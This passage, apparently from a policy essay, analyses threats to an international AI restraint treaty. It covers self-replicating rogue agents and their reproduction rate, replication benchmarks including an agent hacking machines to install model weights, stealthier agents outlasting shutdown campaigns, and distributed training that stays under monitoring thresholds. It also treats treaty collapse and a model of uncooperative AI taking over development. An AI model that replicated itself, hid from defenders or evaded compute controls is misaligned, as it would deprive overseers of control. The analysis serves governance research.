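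Such a population may well be unable to earn enough to sustain itself. It would compete with lawful businesses that run equally good or better models, don't have to hide, and can sign contracts. As AI labour gets cheaper, an agent's earnings should fall towards the cost of running it, leaving nothing to pay for copies. Agents could steal instead, as criminals already do when they take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka treat as a precedent. But theft gives victims a reason to look for the intruder, so agents that steal would be shut down faster as well as copied faster.

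New agents do not have to be copies of existing ones. They could run on an open-weight model, which removes the need to steal a company's weights. Agents might also recruit AI systems that are already running, as happened in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Recruitment can raise *R* without anyone copying a file. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a reproduction number for this kind of spread, in which one misbehaving agent passes its behaviour to others. According to the paper, the number is specific to a deployment and cannot be inferred from a benchmark.

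### What the tests show

The best long-run evidence on AI self-replication is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's RepliBench has 20 tests, each a simplified version of a task an agent would have to do to replicate, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute tracked 11 of these tests over time and usually ran each ten times per model. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

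That is a steep rise, but a model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks would complete the whole process much less often. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. The real stages also vary in difficulty. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. They would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

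Later work combined some of the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported tests in which an agent broke into a computer and installed a working replica, which then did the same to another computer. The chain ran through three such steps. In earlier demonstrations, the agent had access to the target machine from the start. In a related test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed the weights of an open-weight Qwen model in 81% of attempts. Since Claude installed a different model rather than a copy of itself, the 81% does not show how well the installed model would do at the same task.

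*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, counts copying a file on the same machine as self-replication, so its reported success on 65% of combinations of model and task means less than it seems to.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies by how well they measured what they claimed to measure. It labelled the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because only two of the studies covered it, and they pointed in opposite directions. It adds that better evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly, since that would mean releasing an agent onto the internet to see whether it survives. The review covers evidence only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade tests.

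These tests all concern how well agents copy themselves, which is half of *R*. They provide almost no evidence about how quickly cloud companies, police and network administrators would find and remove the copies. A model could score 100% on every benchmark and still have an *R* below 1 if defenders found each copy within hours. Nobody has published a measured *R* for agents in the wild, and there may have been nothing to measure. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) reported no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control in the sense it studied.

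Their study, based partly on interviews with 14 specialists in security and related fields, suggests that defenders would have the most leverage over agents that rely on cloud providers. The most capable models run through a small number of these companies, which can see and cut off the traffic of agents using them. An agent running an open-weight model on its own hardware leaves far less traffic to detect. Much of the difference in *R* between two populations might depend on which kind of model they use, and the spread of open weights favours the population that is harder to find.

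### Turning it off everywhere

If ordinary policing failed, governments would have to consider measures that hit the whole network at once. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND, an American think tank, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*: using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over a wide area, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. He chose options that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone, and he presented the analysis as preliminary.

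None of the three options looks dependable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a press summary of the study, reports that RAND found all three unreliable and very hard to carry out, with enormous collateral damage and a danger of nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, and Barnett points out that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses. A pulse or a shutdown would also disable many of the systems people would need to find the remaining copies.

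Even a successful strike might not last, because a shutdown that removes 99% of the agents leaves *R* unchanged once the network comes back. With an *R* of 1.2, the surviving 1% would grow back to the original number in about 26 generations, unless the population needed a critical size to grow. Lasting control requires lowering *R* permanently. A stored copy of the weights could restart the population years later. Barnett's "almost impossible" seems right for eliminating every copy of a capable system, but it is too pessimistic about keeping a weak population small, which may need only steady policing.

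Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which is hard and perhaps very expensive to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. Self-sustaining agents could cause either. The bounded kind can be as mild as the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines and was still circulating years later, but did not stop governments from making treaties. Unlike Conficker, however, capable agents might devise new ways to spread.

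### Actors who signed nothing

The draft agreement described earlier binds governments, which bind the companies and people on their territory. But no government is responsible for agents that nobody controls. Such agents would not report their chips, admit inspectors or be deterred by sanctions, and some could run on the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored.

Rogue agents would weaken trust between the states that did sign. If American inspectors found an illegal training run in China, or Chinese inspectors found one in the United States, the host could blame rogue agents and the other side might be unable to disprove it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise with a similar problem, in which participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The question of who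 was responsible proved central to bringing other countries into the response.

Control would also be limited by the least careful countries. Suppose *R* is 0.7 in states that search their networks and 1.3 in states that do not. The agents would die out in the first group but multiply in the second, so even the most careful state would face a permanent supply of new agents from abroad, as in Cadotte's model of continuing escapes. Universal participation would therefore matter much more than it does for a training limit, which two countries with most of the chips can do much to enforce.

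A self-sustaining population of agents would not end coordination by itself. States would have a common enemy, which they lack in an ordinary race, and the United States and China could still monitor the large sites needed to train stronger models. Agents with 2025 abilities would be an expensive nuisance to such a regime. The window would close if the agents could do useful AI research, pool many small machines into a large training run, or damage a state badly enough to deter it from acting against them. In each case, the agents would undo the regime's limits faster than governments could restore them. Governments could not foresee this from the reproduction number, which measures how well agents spread rather than what they can do.

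### Selection among the copies

A population that reproduces can also change without anyone deciding that it should. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that evolution needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many successors each variant leaves, none of which requires biology. He focused mainly on competition between companies and between armies, which he expected to favour AIs that deceive, seek power and look after their own interests. Selection would be more direct among agents that copy themselves, because traits that help an agent spread become more common.

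Shutdown campaigns add to the pressure. Cadotte compares them to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. If 99 agents have an *R* of 0.8 and one, slightly better at hiding, has an *R* of 1.2, the total falls on average from 100 to about 16 in twelve generations, and defenders might reasonably think they were winning. By then more than half of the remaining agents belong to the stealthier line, and the total passes 100 again in the 26th generation. A single stealthy agent's line would probably die out, but a large population would produce other agents like it.

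Even though digital copying is nearly perfect, successive agents can vary because they can pass on more than their weights. Cadotte's examples include instructions, code and working notes, which an agent can revise before handing them to a successor. It is unknown whether such differences would affect survival enough to drive evolution, and Cadotte acknowledges that it is uncertain when evolution of this kind will occur.

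In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same logic to a future in which digital minds can copy themselves. Minds that spend resources only on survival and reproduction would outcompete the rest, so enjoyment, friendship and perhaps consciousness could disappear even though no one wanted them to. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help minds survive and reproduce. This would require what he called a singleton, a world order that can solve its coordination problems at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

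This argument gives a reason to coordinate before fast-spreading agents hold much of the world's computing power, even if the agents aren't hostile to begin with. Until then, a few governments and companies have to agree, and all of them want something besides growth. Afterwards, any agreement has to be imposed on, or struck with, a population that selection has filled with the agents least inclined to accept limits.

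*The selfish machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) disputes the evolutionary premise. People choose which AI systems to build and keep, so Boudry and Friederich think the better comparison is dog breeding, which has favoured docility. Their argument is a strong reply to Hendrycks about commercial AI, although customers may prefer a system that only seems docile. The argument does not apply to a population outside human control, and they agree that AIs that had "gone feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

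Intelligent agents, unlike bacteria, might also bargain. They could see that unlimited competition wastes resources and agree among themselves to stop copying in return for secure computing power from governments. For this to work, someone would have to speak for the population, and the promise would have to bind agents that do not exist yet. Cadotte cites 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on how hard it is for an agent to prove that an equally capable successor can be trusted. Any agents that broke the bargain would also leave more copies than those that kept it. Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity would protect people for long, since it gives an AI little reason to cooperate once humans have nothing it needs. Agents that did manage to bind one another would also be more formidable than a disorganised swarm.

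Policing by other AIs looks more promising. Lawful users have most of the world's chips and generally the better models, and a defensive AI does not have to reproduce, so selection need not corrupt it. If defensive AIs halved the average life of a rogue agent, they would halve *R*, which is enough to make any population with a starting *R* below 2 die out. Cadotte compares this policing to the body, which controls the growth of trillions of cells for decades, although cancer shows that the controls can fail.

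These defenders would have to work wherever the rogue agents were, which could mean running an American company's defenders on Chinese networks or a Chinese company's on American ones. A foreign AI that searches computers and shuts down programs is hard to tell from a cyberweapon. Few governments would let such an AI onto their networks during an attack unless they had already agreed what it could inspect, who could stop it and how to check what it had done.

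## What wears the window down gradually?

Even if no dangerous weights escape and no population of rogue agents becomes established, a restraint regime may get harder to build every year. Some slow changes make it less reliable, because violators can do more with the chips that inspectors miss. Others make it harder to accept, because governments, companies and voters would lose more under limits. The best measured of these changes is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

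### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, by designing better architectures, choosing better data and improving the training that follows the main run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A fixed limit on training operations therefore allows more capable models every year, and a small hidden cluster can train models that once required a data centre.

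Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and nobody monitors clusters of up to 16 chips. Someone could train the model on an unmonitored cluster once the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 100,000/16, or 6,250. If it falls by a factor *r* each year, that takes ln 6,250 / ln *r* years. Before then, inspectors would have trouble finding clusters large enough to train the model. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

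| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Researchers disagree about which row is right, partly because they measure different things. The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training (the main run on a very large body of data) from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that training after pre-training contributes another factor of three, which would make about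 nine in all. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the total at several times a year and possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and finds progress of 16 to 60 times a year. That is probably too high, since newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or been trained specifically for the tests. But Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in the discussion of the post that three times a year is too low for catch-up progress. "Catch-up" means matching an ability that someone has already reached, which is easier when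 there is a finished model to imitate. A regime that stopped anyone from training the dangerous model would also leave violators without one to imitate.

A more serious challenge to the short timescales concerns the size of the cluster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined the claim that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's key innovations from small training runs to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they had not tested contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. Together, that makes an improvement of under 100 times over eleven years at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as the training run grows. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach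 used a different method and reached a similar figure of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

If the slow rate applies to small clusters, it would take more than twenty years for 16 chips to be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping altogether unless compute grows too. But it also suggests that the same evidence may reflect researchers finding methods that suit huge computers because those were what they had. A ban on large training runs would give anyone still working on AI, legally or not, a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Progress at small scale could then be faster under the regime than the historical rate.

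Several other assumptions move the dates by a year or two. If the original run took three months and a violator is willing to wait two years, the violator needs only an eighth of the chips. This shortens the estimate by 1.9 years if the compute required falls threefold each year. If the dangerous model would take a million chips today, the estimate lengthens by 2.1 years. Another advance as large as the transformer would remove nearly two years at once, perhaps with little warning.

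The rate also depends on policy, because the draft agreement would ban research into better methods. If the ban halved the speed of progress, so that the compute needed fell threefold every two years, every date in that row would be twice as far away. Epoch AI suspects that most progress so far has come from better data, and the draft's definition of restricted methods includes selecting and generating data. The definition leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change the weights, although some of these also make existing models more capable.

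Governments could respond to any remaining progress by tightening the limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a separate proposal, would let an international agency lower its compute limit for this purpose. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If progress were threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years to keep the same margin of safety. Inspectors would then have to monitor small companies and university laboratories, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

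### Distributed training

A violator who can't hide a large cluster might link many small ones. This normally works badly because the chips in a training run exchange results after every step and need very fast connections. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are merged. AI companies have lawful reasons to want these methods, such as spreading a run over several data centres, and Barnett notes that both they and smaller groups keep publishing better ones.

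The draft agreement counts separate machines as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It also forbids linking machines at any speed to share a workload, but slow links are harder to notice. Sending a terabyte of weights takes just over five minutes at 25 gigabits a second and a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. Clusters that merged their copies of the model once a day could therefore stay far below that threshold.

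Memory is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues cap unmonitored clusters at 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, a limit they chose with distributed training in mind. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so such a cluster could train a model with around 80 billion parameters. The top open models are far larger, with weights that alone take up around a terabyte. Splitting a large model across several clusters avoids the cap, but the clusters must then communicate constantly again.

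Progress also reduces the number of sites needed. Matching 100,000 chips would take 6,250 clusters of 16, costing about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and an operation that large is very unlikely to stay secret. After four years of threefold annual progress, 77 clusters costing less than $40 million would be enough. A state or some criminal groups could manage that.

Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for telltale traffic, intelligence agencies could search for the operators, or governments could further reduce the permitted cluster size. Skilled operators might disguise their traffic, and all of these measures intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

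Growth in the number of chips makes both problems worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If inspectors always miss the same small fraction, the untracked stock grows at the same rate. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model also fell threefold each year, the number of such models the untracked stock could train would rise about tenfold each year. A regime that missed 1% of chips might be safe one year and inadequate two years later.

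### Economic and military dependence

A regime can also come to require sacrifices too great for governments that could easily enforce it. The regime considered here leaves existing models in use, so a hospital that relies on one would keep it, but people would give up the improvements they expect. The sacrifice becomes much greater if somebody trains a dangerous model or if inspectors stop trusting the devices that monitor chips. In the second case, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Those rivals would know that a country whose banks, clinics and army run on the chips could hardly agree to that.

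*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a deeper reason why dependence on AI might be hard to undo. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. A government funded by the profits of AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens can earn a living than one funded by taxes on wages. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose influence even if every system does what its owner wants and none tries to seize power. The losses reinforce each other, since companies made rich by AI can press for laws that speed up the replacement of workers. By the time citizens wanted limits on AI, they might be unable to make their government impose them.

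One reply is that political power does not depend on work, since pensioners do little paid work and few politicians dare to cross them. But pensioners live in states that still need workers and soldiers, so their case shows only that one group can keep its influence without working. Another reply is that people will have AI advisers, which could warn them of what they are losing and help them organise against it. This would help much more if the problem were ignorance than if each country saw the danger but carried on for fear of falling behind the others, which is the coordination problem.

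Economies still seemed to depend little on AI in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A survey of firms doesn't cover personal attachments to AI or military uses, and much of the period came before capable agents. Even so, it suggests most economies could have stopped at their current level of AI without much immediate loss.

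Expectations are much higher than that. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union. It finds that all fourteen heavily emphasize development, six give safety little attention, and long-term risks are largely absent from all of them. Strategy documents tend to show what governments hope for more than what they will do. But a coalition led by the United States and China would need such countries to join, and it would be asking them to give up growth they expect, to prevent a danger that most of them have not put on their agenda.

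Military dependence affects verification more directly than economic dependence does. As armed forces adopt AI, more chips will be in places that no government wants a rival to inspect. Barnett adds that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban, so talking about a future agreement could make it harder to verify.

### Companies and sunk investment

The people who run AI companies got there by believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against milder regulation. Their products may help, since AI can write persuasive material in large quantities. He cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics, though one case is little evidence of how well such methods work.

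Investment in data centres gives many other people a stake in continued AI development. A halt would turn an expected gain into a visible loss for pension funds, builders, landlords and towns that had planned on the tax revenue. Those losses could make a government more reluctant to halt development, even though in principle money already spent should not affect the decision. The buildings could still run existing models, so a halt would destroy only the part of their value that depended on ever better models.

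According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, even though their revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If investors thought a halt was likely, they could stop funding the companies before any law passed, so the companies have reason to fight even modest steps towards a halt. Relying on investors also makes the companies' political influence fragile, because they can lose much of it in a bad quarter. This fits Barnett's judgement that company influence is reversible. That influence would become less fragile if the companies could fund themselves from their own profits.

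### When AI does the research

AI systems now carry out part of the research that improves AI, which could speed up everything described so far. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then find further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements alone could sustain this loop, hardware limits would not hold it back, and safeguards that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient.

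Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for the loop to sustain itself. Let *a* be the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithms become 1% more efficient, apart from any help from AI. Let *b* be the percentage change in that pace when models become 1% more capable, and *c* the percentage by which models become more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

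*a* + *bc* > 1.

If the sum is 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage each year. If it is below 1, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding researchers or chips. In most industries *a* is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find, so without those additions, growth will slow unless *bc* makes up the difference.

To compare the condition with data, they rearrange it into three factors, *p* × *u* × *k* > 1. The factor *p* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The factor *k* is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, which is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if *u*, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%.

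Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude quadrupled their productivity. That works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is "not currently strong enough", though they expect *u* to be rising. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further from the threshold.

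But the conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, *p* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7% a point and the reported 9% would pass it. Research effort has probably sped up as well, which would lower *p* and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The published data are not enough to tell whether the industry has passed the threshold.

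The share of research that AI carries out is a different measure from *u*. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and free of charge, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.75 times as fast, or about a third faster. If AI had done almost none of that work a few months earlier, this gain would meet the 15% test only if the company's models had improved by about two index points or fewer in the meantime. So AI's share of the work could rise rapidly and the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself.

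AI's contribution seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

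Well before the loop can sustain itself, it damages a restraint regime. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, from a threefold to a ninefold efficiency gain each year, 16 chips would be enough after 4.0 years instead of 8.0. Even a temporary burst would do damage, because everyone keeps the efficiency gain after progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, the run can become at most twice as efficient before progress stalls.

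The burst might also be hard to see from outside. The loop needs only a narrow skill at improving algorithms, so it could speed up while AI's effect on jobs and economic growth stayed modest. A government that watched the economy for signs of danger could miss it.

But automated research seems to need a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments remain the bottleneck, limits on chips would slow automated researchers along with everyone else, as long as the limits took effect before those researchers found methods that need much less compute.

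### What could widen the window

Better verification could restore some of the lost reliability. Drawing on a 2024 study of secure chips by Aarne, Fist and Withers, Scher and colleagues think tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible in months. Fitting it to existing chips might take another year or two if governments already knew where the chips were. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the 2024 study. MIRI has continued to work on related problems. In April 2026, it published an analysis of how to catch secret distributed training, and in May it surveyed the indirect ways information can leak from data centres and the defences that could be added to existing centres. Such defences might make a government more willing to accept monitoring equipment it did not build.

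If every new chip had to report its location and the total stock grew 3.3 times a year, chips without the reporting device would make up only about 9% of the world's computing power after two years. Scher and colleagues would object that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, which this growth doesn't reduce. The requirement would keep that number from rising, but someone would still have to find the old chips. Developing and fitting the device could also take three to seven years, while with threefold improvement each year, a cluster of 1,000 chips becomes dangerous in about four.

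Public concern could make limits on AI politically easier. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Signing takes almost no effort, so opposition to data centres may be better evidence of what people will do. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that $85 billion worth had been cancelled over three years. Residents may be more worried about electricity bills, water and noise than about superintelligence, so their opposition could slow construction without leading them to support a treaty.

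Slower data-centre construction would leave fewer chips to track. It might also slow algorithmic progress, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only as training runs grow. But a developer turned away by one town can build in another town or country. If American opposition pushed data centres into countries that would not admit inspectors, the chips could be harder to track even though there were fewer of them.

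## Can slow erosion end in a sudden collapse?

An agreement can keep every member for years as membership becomes more burdensome, then lose them all within months. A simple game shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented, so they aren't estimates about AI.

Suppose many governments are each deciding whether to join an agreement limiting AI. A government that joins has a net gain of *b* × *x* − *c*, where *x* is the share of the other governments that join, *b* is the benefit if all of them do, and *c* is what a government loses by joining, such as economic growth or secrets exposed to inspectors. A government that stays out neither gains nor loses, so joining is better only if *x* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is 1, the threshold is *c*.

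Suppose everyone has joined and the cost is 0.3. Each member gains 0.7, so nobody wants to leave. As the cost rises to 0.99, each member's gain shrinks to 0.01, but still nobody has a reason to leave. Just past 1, the cost exceeds the benefit even with everyone in, and they all leave. Lowering the cost to 0.9 does not restore the agreement, because joining is now worthwhile only if more than 90% of the others join, and none of them has. If each government decides alone, none will join until the cost falls below zero, which means someone would have to pay governments to take part.

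| Cost of taking part | Gain to each member while all take part | Departures that would break the agreement | Share that must join together to restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | More than 70% | More than 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | More than 40% | More than 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | More than 10% | More than 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | More than 1% | More than 99% |
| 1.1 | −0.10 | None needed | No share is enough |

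Someone who judged the agreement by counting its members would see no change between the first row and the fourth. But at a cost of 0.3, the agreement would recover from a quarrel that drove out 15% of its members, while at 0.9 the same quarrel would end it. People would probably blame the quarrel for the collapse, even though the rising cost had made the agreement vulnerable to it.

Erosion also raises the size of the shock needed to restart the agreement. A disaster that frightened half of all governments into joining would revive it at a cost of 0.3 but not at 0.9. A falling benefit has the same effect as a rising cost. If better algorithms let cheats do more with hidden chips, the benefit *b* might drop to 0.5, and a cost of 0.45 would then require 90% participation.

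The collapse is this abrupt partly because the governments are identical. Suppose instead that their costs are spread evenly between 0.81 and 1.01. The 5% with costs above 1 leave. With 95% remaining, the agreement is no longer worthwhile for any government whose cost is above 0.95, so a further 25% leave. Participation is then 70%, which is too low for the rest, so they leave too. The first departures give some warning, but perhaps not much.

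If costs vary more widely, the agreement shrinks gradually. When costs are spread evenly over a range 1.5 wide, everyone takes part at an average cost of 0.25, half do at 0.5 and nobody does at 0.75. (Some costs are then negative, meaning that a few governments would want the limits even if nobody else adopted them.) If the average then falls back to 0.5, half the members return, so there is no hysteresis. In this version of the game, slow pressure ends the agreement suddenly when the spread of costs is narrower than *b* and gradually when it is wider.

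### Hysteresis in the laboratory

People behave this way in experiments. In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Romero (2011) had groups repeatedly play a game in which each person chose high or low effort. High effort cost more and paid off only if everyone in the group chose it. He varied the cost step by step, upwards first for some groups and downwards first for others. At a cost of 0.5, players chose high effort 85% of the time when the cost had risen to that level, but 13% of the time when it had fallen to it, although the game was the same.

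Romero also found that effort could recover. When he cut the cost for a while and then returned it to 0.5, the rate of high effort rose from 13% to 69%. He describes a 2006 experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which temporary bonuses also raised effort, and some of the improvement lasted after the bonuses ended. So a temporary change can produce a lasting improvement in how a group coordinates, and people hope a crisis might do the same for AI.

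The participants in these experiments played for experimental payoffs under rules that everyone knew. Governments have much more at stake and can't be sure that others aren't secretly cheating, but they can also talk, offer side payments and make threats. The experiments show that hysteresis in coordination is real, but not how large it would be in a treaty.

### When only two or three governments matter

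A restraint regime might depend on only two governments, the United States and China. They could negotiate and then join on the same day, at any cost below 1. Confidence in the other government then takes the place of the share of members. If a government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will comply, joining is worth *p* − *c* to it on average, so at a cost of 0.9 each must be more than 90% sure of the other. A broken agreement leaves both less sure, so hysteresis can still occur through lost confidence. Verification would help by raising *p*.

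With three governments of equal weight, participation changes in large steps. If one leaves, each of the remaining two sees half of the others taking part, so they stay if the cost is below 0.5 and leave if it is above. A rise in the cost from 0.49 to 0.51 changes nobody's behaviour while all three take part, but it means that any one government can then end the agreement by leaving.

In Romero's theory, hysteresis is more likely in large groups but still possible between two players. It appears once players respond strongly enough to differences in payoff, and the strength required is proportional to (*N*/(*N* − 1))<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of players. This factor is 4 for two players, about 3.4 for three, and approaches 2.7 as the group grows. Romero also cites a 2006 experiment by Weber, in which groups that started small and grew gradually to 12 members could coordinate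 on high effort, while groups that started with 12 never did. This gives some support for starting with a few governments and adding others.

The game's more serious limit is its assumption that governments gain nothing by staying out. A government that keeps training while its rivals hold back may gain an advantage. If outsiders gain *a* × *x* from the restraint of others, joining beats staying out only when (*b* − *a*) × *x* is greater than *c*. Once *a* is as large as *b*, no agreement with a positive *c* can last without penalties for outsiders, which is why the MIRI draft includes sanctions. The game also assumes that governments would rather restrain AI together than race alone, and it does not show that real governments have this preference.

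### A smooth loss of control

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) models control over AI development rather than treaties, and shows a smoother change. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two competing pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative work makes that generation harder to oversee. Each pool tends to pass its traits on to its successors, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. In the model, developers find and fix some of the misbehaviour.

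In the central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Modest changes to the assumptions give very different results. Halving the leakage or tripling spending on monitoring brings the final share below 10%, while slightly more pessimistic assumptions end in a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool. When the modellers ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain quantities, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs.

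Failure in these runs is generally smooth, but it can be fast. The growth of AI labour sets the pace in the model, and the modellers measure time from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Among runs that end above 20%, the median run crosses 20% about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter cross within about five months and the fastest tenth at around parity, while the slowest quarter take more than three years. Nothing special happens at parity. People hand over work continuously, so no single handover decides whether they keep control, and they have to manage the process throughout.

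This smoothness results partly from the modellers' choice to hold leakage and most other rates constant. They acknowledge that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. They modelled one such jump by raising leakage to 0.9, compared with 0.06 in the central estimate. This represented *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which one generation of AI turns against its developers. With leakage that high, keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% required a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and the rate of repair. The model can't be used to estimate how likely such a jump is.

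EleutherAI lists other weaknesses in the model. Several important quantities rest on weak proxies, and the calendar dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling about every five months. The model treats all current misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, but most of it does not. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. Letting the rates fluctuate makes the results worse, cutting the proportion of safe runs from 35% to between 20% and 29%. The model also leaves out any response by governments, and EleutherAI trusts it less once the uncooperative share passes 10%. The central result of 25% falls in that less reliable range, so it is better read as "above the line" than as a forecast.

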